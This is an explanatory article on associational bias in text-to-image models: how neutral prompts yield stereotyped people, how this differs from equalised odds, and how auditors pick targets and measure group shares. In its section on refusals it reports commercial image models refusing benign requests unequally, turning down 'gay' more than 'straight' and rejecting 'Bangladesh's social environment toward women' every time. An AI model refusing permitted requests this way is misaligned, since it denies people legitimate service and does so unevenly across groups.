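# Associational bias in text-to-image models: why neutral prompts produce stereotyped people

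## What is associational bias in image generation?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. These models reached the general public in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and the openly released Stable Diffusion came out within about two months of each other. People now use them for advertisements, book illustrations and stock photographs. Many of these pictures include people, and often the prompt doesn't specify who they should be.

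A model might generate 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" and show men in 90 of them. Each of those 90 images is a reasonable response, since many doctors are men, and the skew is visible only across the whole set. If the model were equally likely to draw a woman or a man, the chance of getting 90 or more men would be less than one in a quadrillion, so something in the system ties the word "doctor" to men.

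Associational bias is a systematic link in a model's outputs between a concept in the prompt and a demographic group that the prompt does not mention. The usual example is doctors drawn as men and nurses as women, but the concept need not be a job. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, start from prompts such as "a person doing sports" and "a person feeling happy". In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), people shown playing music are mostly male, and in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), prompts for negative emotions produce older, male and white faces.

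The group share, written P(group | prompt), is the fraction of a prompt's images that show a particular group. The bar means "given". In the example, P(man | "a photo of a doctor") is 0.90. Real values can be more extreme. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations, and its classification method put the share of women among flight attendants at 1.00.

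A group's share of the images for one prompt is hard to interpret without its share for other prompts. If a model draws 90 men for "a doctor" and also 90 for "a person", then "doctor" adds nothing to the model's male default. If "a person" gives 50 men and "a nurse" gives five, the difference comes from the job title. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, call the first pattern default generation and the second occupational association. Both fit the definition above, since "person" is a concept too, but they may call for different explanations. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, found both patterns in systems from October 2022. Midjourney drew more men for words like "dominating" and more women for words like "powerless", whereas DALL-E 2 drew more men than women for both kinds of words.

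Whether 0.90 is too high depends on the target distribution, which is the split the images should match. The target could be an even split, the share of men among working doctors, or the share in the model's training images. People who agree on the measured share can still disagree about the target. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, criticize researchers for conflating the two, and they reserve "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the goal.

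### Why a neutral prompt still produces someone in particular

A neutral prompt asks for a person without stating gender, race, age or another demographic trait. The standard account of how models handle such prompts comes from *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022), which starts from the observation that texts and images leave out different things. English grammar lets someone write "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender, but a visible face in a picture has some apparent age, some skin tone and, usually, some apparent gender. When the prompt omits these traits, the model is likely to fill them in using correlations in its training data.

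Most of this filling-in is welcome, because users don't want to specify where the light comes from, that people should be wearing clothes, or that a monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut it with. The bias lies in repeatedly filling the same gap in the same way. Underspecification alone isn't bias, since every prompt leaves details out, and a model that chose a doctor's gender at random would still have to fill the same gap.

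Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways a system can handle traits that the prompt doesn't specify. It can return something equally vague, such as a stick figure or a person seen from behind, or it can return a varied set of pictures, so that "a boss" yields many different people. Fraser and colleagues measured how often three systems produced the vague kind. They labelled 408 images from each system and counted those in which at least one of three annotators could find no cue to a trait. The rate was between 0 and 6% for gender, 1 and 6% for skin colour, and 4 and 11% for age. Their prompts asked for portraits, which more or less require a face, so looser prompts would probably give higher rates. Still, someone who wants a picture of a doctor usually wants to see the doctor, which favours the varied set. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this option raises the difficult question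 of which range of people the set should cover.

A stereotyped default can persist even when the prompt asks for the opposite trait, so it does more than fill in details the prompt leaves out. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing each scene in three versions, one neutral, one with the stereotypical trait and one with its opposite. Qwen-Image, an open-weight model from Alibaba, drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". Asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every sampled image. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time.

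Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image already tended to produce the stereotype, so these rates don't describe prompts in general. But the gap between the two kinds of request widened as the default got stronger, including on Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used to choose the scenes. An association can evidently be strong enough to compete with the words of the prompt.

### From caption to picture

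Most current image models work in roughly the same way. Smith and colleagues describe three components that older diffusion models share with newer "flow-matching" ones: a text encoder, an image backbone and a compression stage.

Text-to-image models are trained on captioned images, mostly from the web. According to Fraser and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's developers first trained it on about 2.3 billion image–caption pairs, then on a subset of 600 million that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. During training, the developers add noise to a picture and adjust the network until it can remove the noise, using the caption as a hint. Over billions of examples, the network learns which visual features go with which words. If most pictures with "doctor" in the caption show men, the network learns to associate the word with men, just as it learns to associate it with stethoscopes.

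When a user types a prompt, the text encoder turns it into embeddings, lists of numbers that guide image generation. Many models use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or T5, which was trained on text alone. Developers often use a ready-made encoder without changing it, so the image model inherits any associations the encoder has learned, such as those about doctors. Some newer systems, such as Qwen-Image, use a full language model as the encoder. This kind of encoder can take a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user never sees. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) shows that this instruction can add demographic assumptions to the embeddings of a neutral prompt before image generation begins.

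The image backbone, which is either a U-Net (the older design) or a diffusion transformer, generates the image. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the embeddings. Dai and colleagues used 50 of these steps for Qwen-Image and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the process. To save computation, many models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into the finished picture. Smith and colleagues suspect that this compression loses details that were rare in training, such as particular skin tones.

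The random start is what makes a group share meaningful. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. In an open model the same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture, and a new seed gives a new one. Running "a photo of a doctor" 100 times therefore means trying 100 random starts and counting where they end up:

P(group | prompt) = Pr[ r(G(z, prompt)) = group ]

Here z is the starting noise, G is everything from the text encoder to the decoder, and r is the label a viewer or classifier gives the finished picture. The 90 men in 100 pictures are an estimate of this probability, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

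In a commercial product, G may include more than the network. Before Fraser and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI had extended DALL-E 2 to diversify its output for prompts like "a portrait of a teacher". Face counts from such a product therefore reflect both the model and the company's policy.

### What it means to say that an image shows a woman

The r in the formula calls for some caution because it relies on perceived group, which is the gender, race or age that a viewer or classifier reads from an image. A doctor in a generated image is not a real person, so he has no gender identity, ancestry or date of birth for a label to match. "An image of a woman" is shorthand for an image that people or software read as showing a woman. Wan and colleagues, who reviewed 36 papers, note that "gender" in this literature always has to mean presentation and roles, because a synthetic image contains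 nothing else.

For some purposes, appearance is still the right thing to count, because any effect that a run of male doctors has on viewers comes through what they see. But people don't all see the same thing. Fraser and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Across the three systems, kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 for gender but only from 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour, partly because the lighting in the pictures varied. The annotators were the three authors, all women in their thirties and forties with lighter to medium skin, and they note that their backgrounds may have influenced the labels.

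The categories are even cruder, since only six of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed look beyond men and women. Fraser and colleagues did offer a gender-neutral label, but studies that count only men and women cannot show who is missing from the images. Nonbinary people seem to be among those missing. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images of a "person" resembled its images of nonbinary people less than those of any other gender compared.

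Race labels have the same problem, but worse. Bianchi and colleagues sorted generated faces into White, Black and Asian, following categories in US official statistics. They took photographs of people who had stated their own race, averaged CLIP's numerical representations of the photographs in each group, and assigned each generated face to the nearest average. This method puts every face in one of the three groups, even a face that most viewers would call Latino or Middle Eastern. Fraser and colleagues avoided race and labelled skin from lighter to darker. That is easier to defend, but viewers can see two faces of the same tone as different races, so results about skin tone and results about race are not interchangeable.

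Some traits are hard to see in a picture. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and social class, the AI judges that Dai and colleagues used could identify neither the stereotype nor its opposite in more than 70% of neutral images. A model can look unbiased on such traits just because its images don't show them, so there is good reason to focus on gender, race or skin tone, and age.

### Other biases in image models

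The word "bias" also refers to several other faults, and authors classify them differently. Smith and colleagues classify a surplus of men for a neutral job prompt as "representation bias", but dark-skinned faces for "a person stealing" as "stereotyping bias". Both are associational by the definition used here, because the images show a group that the prompt did not mention. Dogan and colleagues distinguish associational bias from predictive measures such as equalised odds, which compare a classifier's error rates across groups.

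In stereotyped depiction of a named group, the prompt specifies the group and the model adds stereotyped surroundings. When Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for an American man with his car, the car was new and shiny; for an Ethiopian or Iraqi man, it was broken and in bad condition. The relevant probability here is P(broken car | Ethiopian man), which is conditioned on the group, whereas associational bias concerns the probability of a group given a neutral prompt. Neither probability determines the other, so a model could draw men and women equally often as doctors and still show every Ethiopian man with a broken car.

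A model can also draw some groups worse than others. Smith and colleagues give the example of pictures that joined white torsos to Black limbs. Counting the people from each group can miss this kind of fault. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore does more than compare the racial mix of the images with demographic benchmarks. It separately measures skin tone and how similar the images are to one another, to catch differences in quality that the comparison misses.

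Models can also refuse requests for some identities more often than others. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked two commercial models to alter AI-generated faces so that the person would look, for example, Hispanic and gay. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini still refused between 17 and 30% of requests after five tries, depending on the set of faces. It refused requests for "gay" more often than "straight", and for Asian and Hispanic more often than Black or White. Google's model refused almost no requests.

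Refusals are easy to overlook because they add no images to the group share. Dai and colleagues found that a newer Google model, Nano Banana 2, returned no image for 44% of their race prompts. It rejected "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" on every attempt, although the prompt contains no slur or violence. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned nothing for only 0.3% of all requests, so the two models' average bias scores are based on different sets of prompts. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing such a model only on the prompts it answers and reporting its refusal rate next to its score.

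## How does it differ from unequal error rates such as equalised odds?

Most formal definitions of fairness in machine learning come from research on decisions about real people, such as who gets a loan or a place at university. They use up to three facts about each person: the protected group A, the true outcome Y and the system's prediction Ŷ. For a loan, Y = 1 could mean that the person would repay, and Ŷ = 1 that the system predicts repayment and approves the loan.

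Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define a version that tolerates a small gap. It requires the total variation distance between the two groups' outcome distributions to be at most some number ε. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the difference between the two approval rates.

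A system can satisfy parity and still treat people badly. For example, a firm could interview the same proportion of candidates from two groups but deliberately pick unqualified people from one of them, then use the results to justify discriminating against that group later.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a bank that predicted every repayment correctly would approve them at different rates and so violate parity. They propose equalised odds instead, which requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same Y:

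P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who would repay a loan (y = 1), equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates, meaning that the same fraction in each group gets a loan. Among people who would default (y = 0), it requires equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true-positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions.

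### Why a neutral prompt has no error rate

To check equalised odds, an auditor needs the group, the true outcome and the prediction for each case. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify a group, since the group appears only once the model has drawn someone. There is no true outcome either, because pictures of male and female doctors are both correct.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Who Should Be Generated?* about characters that language models invent, and it applies equally to images. They review 13 fairness criteria and find that none determines who should appear. Most need something that a neutral prompt lacks, such as existing people, a group in the input or a known outcome. One criterion, fairness through unawareness, only forbids the system from using the group as an input. A model given a neutral prompt satisfies this criterion automatically, even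 if it draws only men.

Error rates make sense when the input has a right answer. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that turn blurry photographs into sharp ones. One such program, PULSE, turned a blurry photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. This is an error because the original shows a real person, and researchers can count such errors by group. Jalal and colleagues counted them for cats and dogs. When 80% of the training pictures were dogs, PULSE turned 80% of cats into dogs and 2% of dogs into cats.

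Suppose a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurry picture, but there are four dogs for every cat. The odds are then two to one that the animal is a dog, so a program that always picks the more likely answer draws a dog every time it gets that picture.

A text prompt can also have a right answer if it names the group. Qwen-Image made an error that an auditor can count when it drew a man for "a woman mover", but not when it drew a man for "a mover", which doesn't specify a gender.

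### A fair classifier and a skewed generator

Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 400 doctors, of whom 300 are men and 100 are women. The other 600 people are 300 men and 300 women who are not doctors. A classifier searches the collection for doctors. For both sexes, it flags 90% of the doctors and 10% of the non-doctors.

| | Doctors | Doctors flagged | Non-doctors | Non-doctors flagged |
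|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 270 | 300 | 30 |
| Women | 100 | 90 | 300 | 30 |

This classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly. It violates demographic parity, because it flags 300 of the 600 men (50%) but only 120 of the 400 women (30%).

Now suppose an image generator trained on the same photographs reproduces their proportions. When a user asks for a doctor, it draws a man 75% of the time, since 300 of the 400 doctors are men. When a user asks for a non-doctor, it draws a man 50% of the time, so the word "doctor" raises the share of men by 25 percentage points. This increase is associational bias, and it comes from the same photographs on which the classifier has equal error rates.

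The two measurements run in opposite directions. To check equalised odds, an auditor starts with men and women and counts the predictions. To measure associational bias, the auditor starts with the job and counts the men and women. Bayes' rule connects a probability in one direction to the probability in the other:

P(man | doctor) = P(doctor | man) × P(man) / P(doctor) = 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 0.75

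It is more informative to write the same rule as a ratio of men to women:

P(man | doctor) / P(woman | doctor) = [P(doctor | man) / P(doctor | woman)] × [P(man) / P(woman)] = 2 × 1.5 = 3

The 2 means that a man in this collection is twice as likely as a woman to be a doctor. The 1.5 means that the collection has 1.5 men for every woman. A generator could therefore draw three male doctors for every female one because of a strong link between men and medicine, because its training data has many more men than women, or, as here, because of both.

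These formulas don't include the prediction Ŷ. If the classifier started missing half of the female doctors, it would violate equalised odds, but the generator would still draw 75% men. Using a fair classifier to collect doctor photographs for training wouldn't correct the generator's skew either, because 300 of the 420 flagged photographs (71%) would show men.

Confusing the two directions can lead developers to fix the wrong component. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined a system that labelled both the objects and the gender of the people in photographs. Of the training photographs with keyboards, 70% showed men, but the figure rose to 83% when the system supplied both labels. The fault lay in the gender labels, since the system labelled 78% of the people as men in photographs that really contained a keyboard. It under-reported keyboards in photographs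 of men, labelling them in only 0.20% of those photographs when the true figure was 0.32%.

Wang and Russakovsky point out that a developer can remove this kind of error by not predicting gender at all. The developer of an image generator rarely has that option, since a visible face usually has some apparent gender.

### Equal shares, unequal quality

Conversely, a generator could draw 50 male and 50 female doctors but make the women distorted or nearly identical to one another. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) proves that equal shares give no protection against this.

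The quality measure is a divergence, a number that is zero when the generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones and grows as the two distributions become less alike. If a model has the right group shares, its overall divergence is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by share. In the simplest example, the two groups are equal in size and two models both have an overall divergence of 1. One model has nearly the same divergence for both groups, while the other has 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

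The proof shows only that such models can exist, so Vérine and colleagues also tested real face generators, which take no text prompt. They forced the generators to produce fixed shares of men and women, then measured precision (the share of generated faces that fall within the range of real ones) and recall (the share of the real range that the generator covers). The gaps between men and women reached 3.2 percentage points for precision and 7.7 for recall. These gaps are small compared with the theoretical worst case, but counting the men and women generated would not have revealed them.

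### What should the shares be?

Since a neutral prompt has no error rate, auditors need another standard to compare the images with. Smith and colleagues sort the standards in the text-to-image literature into three types: an even split, proportional representation (matching real-world statistics) and performance parity (equal quality for every group).

The names of these measures can be misleading. Smith and colleagues call the even split "demographic parity", but for a classifier that term means only that the prediction doesn't depend on the group. The closest equivalent for a generator would be producing the same share of each group for every prompt, so a model that always drew 90% men would qualify. Vérine and colleagues call equal shares "equalized generative odds", although their definition doesn't involve error rates.

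The amount of bias an auditor finds depends on the target. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts Strong Demographic Parity, a stricter classifier criterion, to the guidance scale, and defines bias as the generated share minus the target share. For the generator that draws 75% male doctors, the bias is 25 percentage points if the target is an even split, 15 if it is the 60% share of men in the whole collection, and zero if it is the share of men among the collection's doctors.

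Zheng and colleagues asked six language models 30 times each to create a character who is a CEO in the United States. Between 77 and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an even split would be 50%. These models exceed all three benchmarks, but a model that produced 40% women would have too many compared with actual chief executives and too few compared with residents or an even split.

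An even split needs no demographic statistics, and it keeps existing inequalities in the job market out of the pictures. It is also one of the few possible targets for prompts that have no matching statistics, such as "a happy person". The system in Nizam and Davis's *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) uses a language model to look up demographic figures for a prompt, then rewrites the prompt to match them. When no figures exist, it aims by default for equal shares of six skin types.

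An even split depends on how one draws the categories. If they are White, Black and Asian, each gets a third of the images. Dividing Asian into South Asian and East Asian gives each category a quarter and raises the total Asian share from a third to half. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection and add that an even split gives each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. Someone who wants minorities to be more visible could reply that this is the aim, but they would need to argue for that goal, so an even split isn't a neutral default.

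Proportional representation can avoid the problem with categories, because a model whose images matched a population in every respect would show each group in the right proportion, however one divided people up. Jalal and colleagues prove a version of this for image reconstruction. It is still difficult to decide which population to match.

One possible target is the demographic makeup of the people who do the job. This suits a user who wants a realistic picture of a workforce, or of a hospital in 1950. Zheng and colleagues object to it as a general default because discrimination and unequal access to training helped shape the current workforce. Accurate statistics on who works as a CEO don't show that pictures of CEOs should match them, and a picture can show the work accurately whoever is doing it. Zheng and colleagues would use this target only where someone has a separate reason to match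 the workforce.

For ordinary prompts, Zheng and colleagues prefer to use the residents of the place named in the prompt as the benchmark. They argue that a request for a CEO in the United States asks for an invented member of American society, so it matters whether residents of every group can appear. Unless there is a reason to give some residents more weight than others, each group should appear in proportion to its share of the population. This makes the target the same for every job, so about half of all midwives in the images would be men, which many users would find odd. Zheng and colleagues present the first step of this argument as a premise that others may reject.

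Their argument is also harder to apply to most image prompts, because "a photo of a doctor" names no country. Nizam and Davis default to worldwide figures when these are available. Official statistics also usually count people by race, while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the images. For targets based on occupational statistics, they can therefore report whether the images moved in the expected direction, but not how far they are from the target.

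The population could also be the training images. Jalal and colleagues define conditional proportional representation, which requires a program's outputs for a given input to have the same group shares as the true images behind that input. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) includes text-to-image models among the systems that such criteria cover, with the prompt as the input. If the "true images" for a prompt are the training images that fit it, the doctor generator should draw 75% men. This target helps to identify what the model itself adds to the skew, but it is a weak standard of fairness because it accepts whatever associations the data contains. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limitation in their own measure.

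Performance parity concerns how well a model draws each group, so it can't replace a target for each group's share of the images. A generator that draws 75% male doctors satisfies it if it draws the women just as well. Pursuing parity can also reduce performance for the better-covered group. Vérine and colleagues retrained one face generator to concentrate on whichever group it was drawing worse, which narrowed the gap in recall from 4.2 points to 0.2. But recall for the better-covered group dropped from 91.7% to 86.6%, a fall larger than the original gap.

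### How close is close enough?

Smith and colleagues use the term target fairness for studies that name an ideal and measure the distance to it. Threshold fairness also requires setting in advance how much deviation is acceptable. If a developer reduces the share of men among generated doctors from 90% to 75%, the model has moved closer to an even split, but without a threshold nobody can say whether it passes.

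An auditor who uses a threshold must also account for sampling error. Suppose the rule is that men should make up 40 to 60% of the images. A model that draws 56 men in 100 images seems to pass, but the margin of error is about ten points, so the true share could be as high as 66%. With 560 men in 1,000 images, the margin shrinks to about three points and the model passes.

Hardt and colleagues mention a similar rule for decisions about people, the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which compares the approval rates of two groups as a ratio. The doctor classifier would fail this rule despite its equal error rates, because it flags women at 60% of the rate for men.

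Smith and colleagues think a study needs a threshold if it claims that a model is fair or fit for release, but not if it is an exploratory audit or a comparison between models. The distinction between target fairness and threshold fairness is hard to draw in practice. A 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American workforce statistics, and Smith and colleagues describe it as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another.

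A threshold doesn't make the target easier to defend. Zheng and colleagues scored language models' outputs on race, religion and sexual orientation against population shares, then rescored the same outputs against an even split. Between 13% and 40% of the pass-or-fail results changed, depending on the tolerance, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Smith and colleagues criticise most papers for not defending their targets, and add that a model can meet a 50/50 target and still serve one group badly.

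### Representational and allocative harm

An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity from members of a group. Loans and university places are the standard examples of such resources and opportunities in the classifier literature. Dwork and colleagues start from a newspaper report that a credit card company used tracking data to decide which cards to show visitors to its website, a practice that could steer minorities towards worse offers.

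A representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, or in its absence. Zheng and colleagues list stereotyping, demeaning portrayal and erasure, and they trace the concern to Gaye Tuchman's 1978 work on the "symbolic annihilation" of women by the mass media. The skewed doctor generator causes this kind of harm. It gives women less chance than men of being pictured as doctors, though no woman loses a medical job when it draws a man.

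Associational bias can lead to allocative harm if the pictures feed into decisions about people. Employers who see mostly male doctors may come to expect them, or the pictures may be used as training data. Suppose a company trains a doctor classifier on generated images in which 90% of the doctors and half of the non-doctors are men. Looking male is then evidence of being a doctor, so the classifier will probably miss a larger share of female doctors than of male doctors. Wang and Russakovsky describe the same mechanism with 80 photographs, in which 30 of 40 women but 10 of 40 men are painting. A classifier trained on them is likely to report painting too often for women and too rarely for men.

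At that point the generator's associational bias has led to a violation of equalised odds, because the classifier predicts the jobs of real people, and those predictions can be right or wrong. If the company uses it to decide whose profile appears in a directory of doctors, some female doctors will lose patients. Nizam and Davis cite earlier research on a related feedback loop, in which synthetic images used as training data reinforce demographic imbalances over time. Whether a biased generator leads to unfair decisions depends on how much real data the developer mixes in, and on whether anyone tests the classifier's error rates on real photographs of both sexes.

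Refusals create unequal access more directly, because the service itself is the resource being withheld. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate generative models, lists unequal access, including refusals and deflections, among the fairness concerns. When OpenAI's image model refused requests for "gay" more often than "straight", the people who wanted those pictures got less from the product, regardless of how often each group appeared in the images it did return.

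## How is it measured?

After choosing a target, an auditor generates many images from neutral prompts, labels the people in them and compares each group's share with the target. Choices at each step can change the result. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) describes its choices in enough detail to serve as an example. The study mainly tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skew in its training data, which required a large audit of the model's images.

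### Concepts and wording

Seshadri and colleagues tested 62 occupations. They picked some that were mostly male in the training images (CEO, engineer), some that were mostly female (dietitian, receptionist) and some that they considered fairly balanced (attorney, journalist). A list needs this spread so that the auditor can distinguish a link between gender and particular jobs from a general tendency to produce men.

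They then wrote four neutral phrasings for each job. These are some of the percentages of women they found in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Job | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" | "A photo of… smiling" | "A photo of… at work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 42.8 | 9.4 | 43.1 | 65.1 |
| Surgeon | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Doctor | 33.7 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 57.6 |
| Photographer | 52.0 | 27.5 | 46.5 | 13.2 |
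| Engineer | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Nurse | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

An auditor who used only the prompt "a portrait photo of an attorney" would report that the model draws attorneys as men, while one who used only "a photo of an attorney at work" would report a female majority. Both counts would be accurate. The wording has a large effect for jobs with weaker gender associations, but little for engineers and nurses, where the association is very strong. "At work" raises the share of women among attorneys and lowers it among photographers.

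Rewording a prompt can have a large effect on the measured bias even when the meaning stays the same. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo with the face of a person" and got 54.8% women. Replacing "a person" with "one person" lowered the figure to 22.6%. People labelled these images by hand, so the difference doesn't come from a faulty classifier. A single percentage for "attorney" or "person" therefore means little without the exact prompt, and an audit should report the result for each phrasing as well as the average.

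### Settings, seeds and discarded images

The auditor has to fix the model version, the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale, because changing any of these can change who appears in the images. Seshadri and colleagues used the default settings of 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They generated 500 images from different seeds for each combination of job and phrasing. Across two versions of the model, this came to 248,000 images, which took about 240 hours to generate on one graphics card.

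To compare settings, an auditor can reuse the same seeds under each one, as *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does. Every setting then starts from the same noise, so differences between the results can't come from different seeds.

Some images will show nobody, a crowd, or a person whose face is hidden. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images in which a face detector found exactly one face, then dropped those where their classifier was less than 90% sure of the gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ignored any person less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time below that size.

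Discarding images can skew the result. Suppose 100 images contain 60 men, 20 women and 20 people the software can't classify. Auditors who discard those 20 will report 25% women, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how a human viewer would label them. If women in hard hats and overalls are harder for the software to classify than men in the same clothes, auditors will discard a larger share of the women than of the men. They should therefore report how many images they discarded for each prompt.

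### How reliable are the labels?

With hundreds of thousands of images, software has to do most of the labelling. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to compare each picture with the phrases "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and labelled it with the closer match. Seven people also labelled a random sample of 200 images. They agreed almost perfectly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement), and CLIP matched the majority label 98% of the time.

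Labels for race are much less reliable than labels for gender. Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier to label people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. The classifier sorts people into seven groups (Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White), with an extra label for unclear cases. Two annotators labelled 648 images by hand. For race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.638 between the humans and the classifier, and was only 0.654 between the two humans. If all eight labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 70% of images. For gender, the classifier never confused men with women, and the disagreements were about people whose gender the annotators found unclear or pictures that showed both men and women.

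The classifier already agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, so better software wouldn't help much. The disagreement comes from the categories, because annotators had trouble distinguishing White, Latino and Middle Eastern people from one another, and East Asian from Southeast Asian people. This might make a finding that a model draws twice as many Latino as Middle Eastern people unreliable, but it probably wouldn't affect a finding that the model draws far more White than Black people, since those two categories aren't commonly confused.

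Classifier errors can especially distort the counts of small groups. Suppose most viewers would see 80 White people and 4 Latino people in a set of 100 images. If the classifier labels a tenth of the White people as Latino, the Latino count rises from 4 to 12, and the model's output looks more diverse than it is.

Merging racial categories makes the labels more reliable, but the results no longer show each group separately. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* evaluates images with a race classifier that puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one class, so the "white" shares in its results cover all three.

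CLIP labels carry a further risk when the generator's text encoder is also CLIP, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If CLIP associates engineering with men, the association that skews the images could also lead the classifier to label an ambiguous person at a drawing board as a man. The audit would then overstate the skew, most of all for the most stereotyped jobs. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP inherits biases from its training data. Their check on 200 images shows that the problem is small on average, but that is only about three images for each of the 62 jobs, too few to reveal a classifier that fails on, for example, female mechanics. An auditor can guard against this by hand-labelling a sample for every job or repeating the count with an unrelated classifier.

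### Correcting for classifier error

If the classifier's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of women (its sensitivity) and 98% of men (its specificity), so that it mistakes 2% of men for women. If p is the true share of women, the share it reports will be

observed = 0.90 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

Suppose it reports 12% women. Solving for p gives

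p = (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.114

so the corrected share is about 11.4%. The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, which they don't do at other shares. If women really made up half of the images, this classifier would report 46%. If they made up 1%, it would report 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure, because almost everyone in the images is a man whom it could mislabel.

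Teo and colleagues use this formula and show that classifier errors matter even when the classifier is good. Annotators found 64.2% women among faces from StyleGAN2, a face generator that takes no prompt. A classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a 95% confidence interval of 60.2 to 61.8%, which is narrow but doesn't contain the true value. The correction moved the estimate to 63.8%. For Stable Diffusion, they used CLIP as the classifier, with 98.7% accuracy. Its uncorrected estimate for "an individual" was 20.3% women, compared with the annotators' 18.6%.

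Teo and colleagues conclude that some published improvements in fairness are doubtful because they are smaller than the measurement error. This is a fair warning, but the improvements may still be real, because much of the classifier's error cancels when the same classifier labels the images from both models. With the error rates in the example, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.8. The more serious problem arises when the error rates differ between the two models, for instance because one of them generates more androgynous people.

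This correction cannot be used for race in this form because it needs true labels to define the error rates, and viewers disagree about race too often to supply them.

### From shares to a score

With two groups, the simplest score is the distance from an even split:

distance = |P(woman | prompt) − 0.5|

For the attorney prompts, the distance from an even split is 40.6 percentage points for "a portrait photo" and 15.1 for "at work". This score ignores whether the majority is male or female, which matters when an auditor averages over several prompts. The average share of women over the four attorney phrasings is 40.1%, about 10 points from an even split. But the average of the four distances is about 17 points, because the female majority in one phrasing no longer offsets the male majorities in the others. Opposite majorities also offset each other across jobs. In *Exposing Hidden Biases*,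 a standard list of occupation prompts gave 53% men on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which looks balanced only because the male and female stereotypes cancel out.

If the target is the workforce, the auditor subtracts the real share from the generated one:

gap = P(woman | prompt) − share of women in the job

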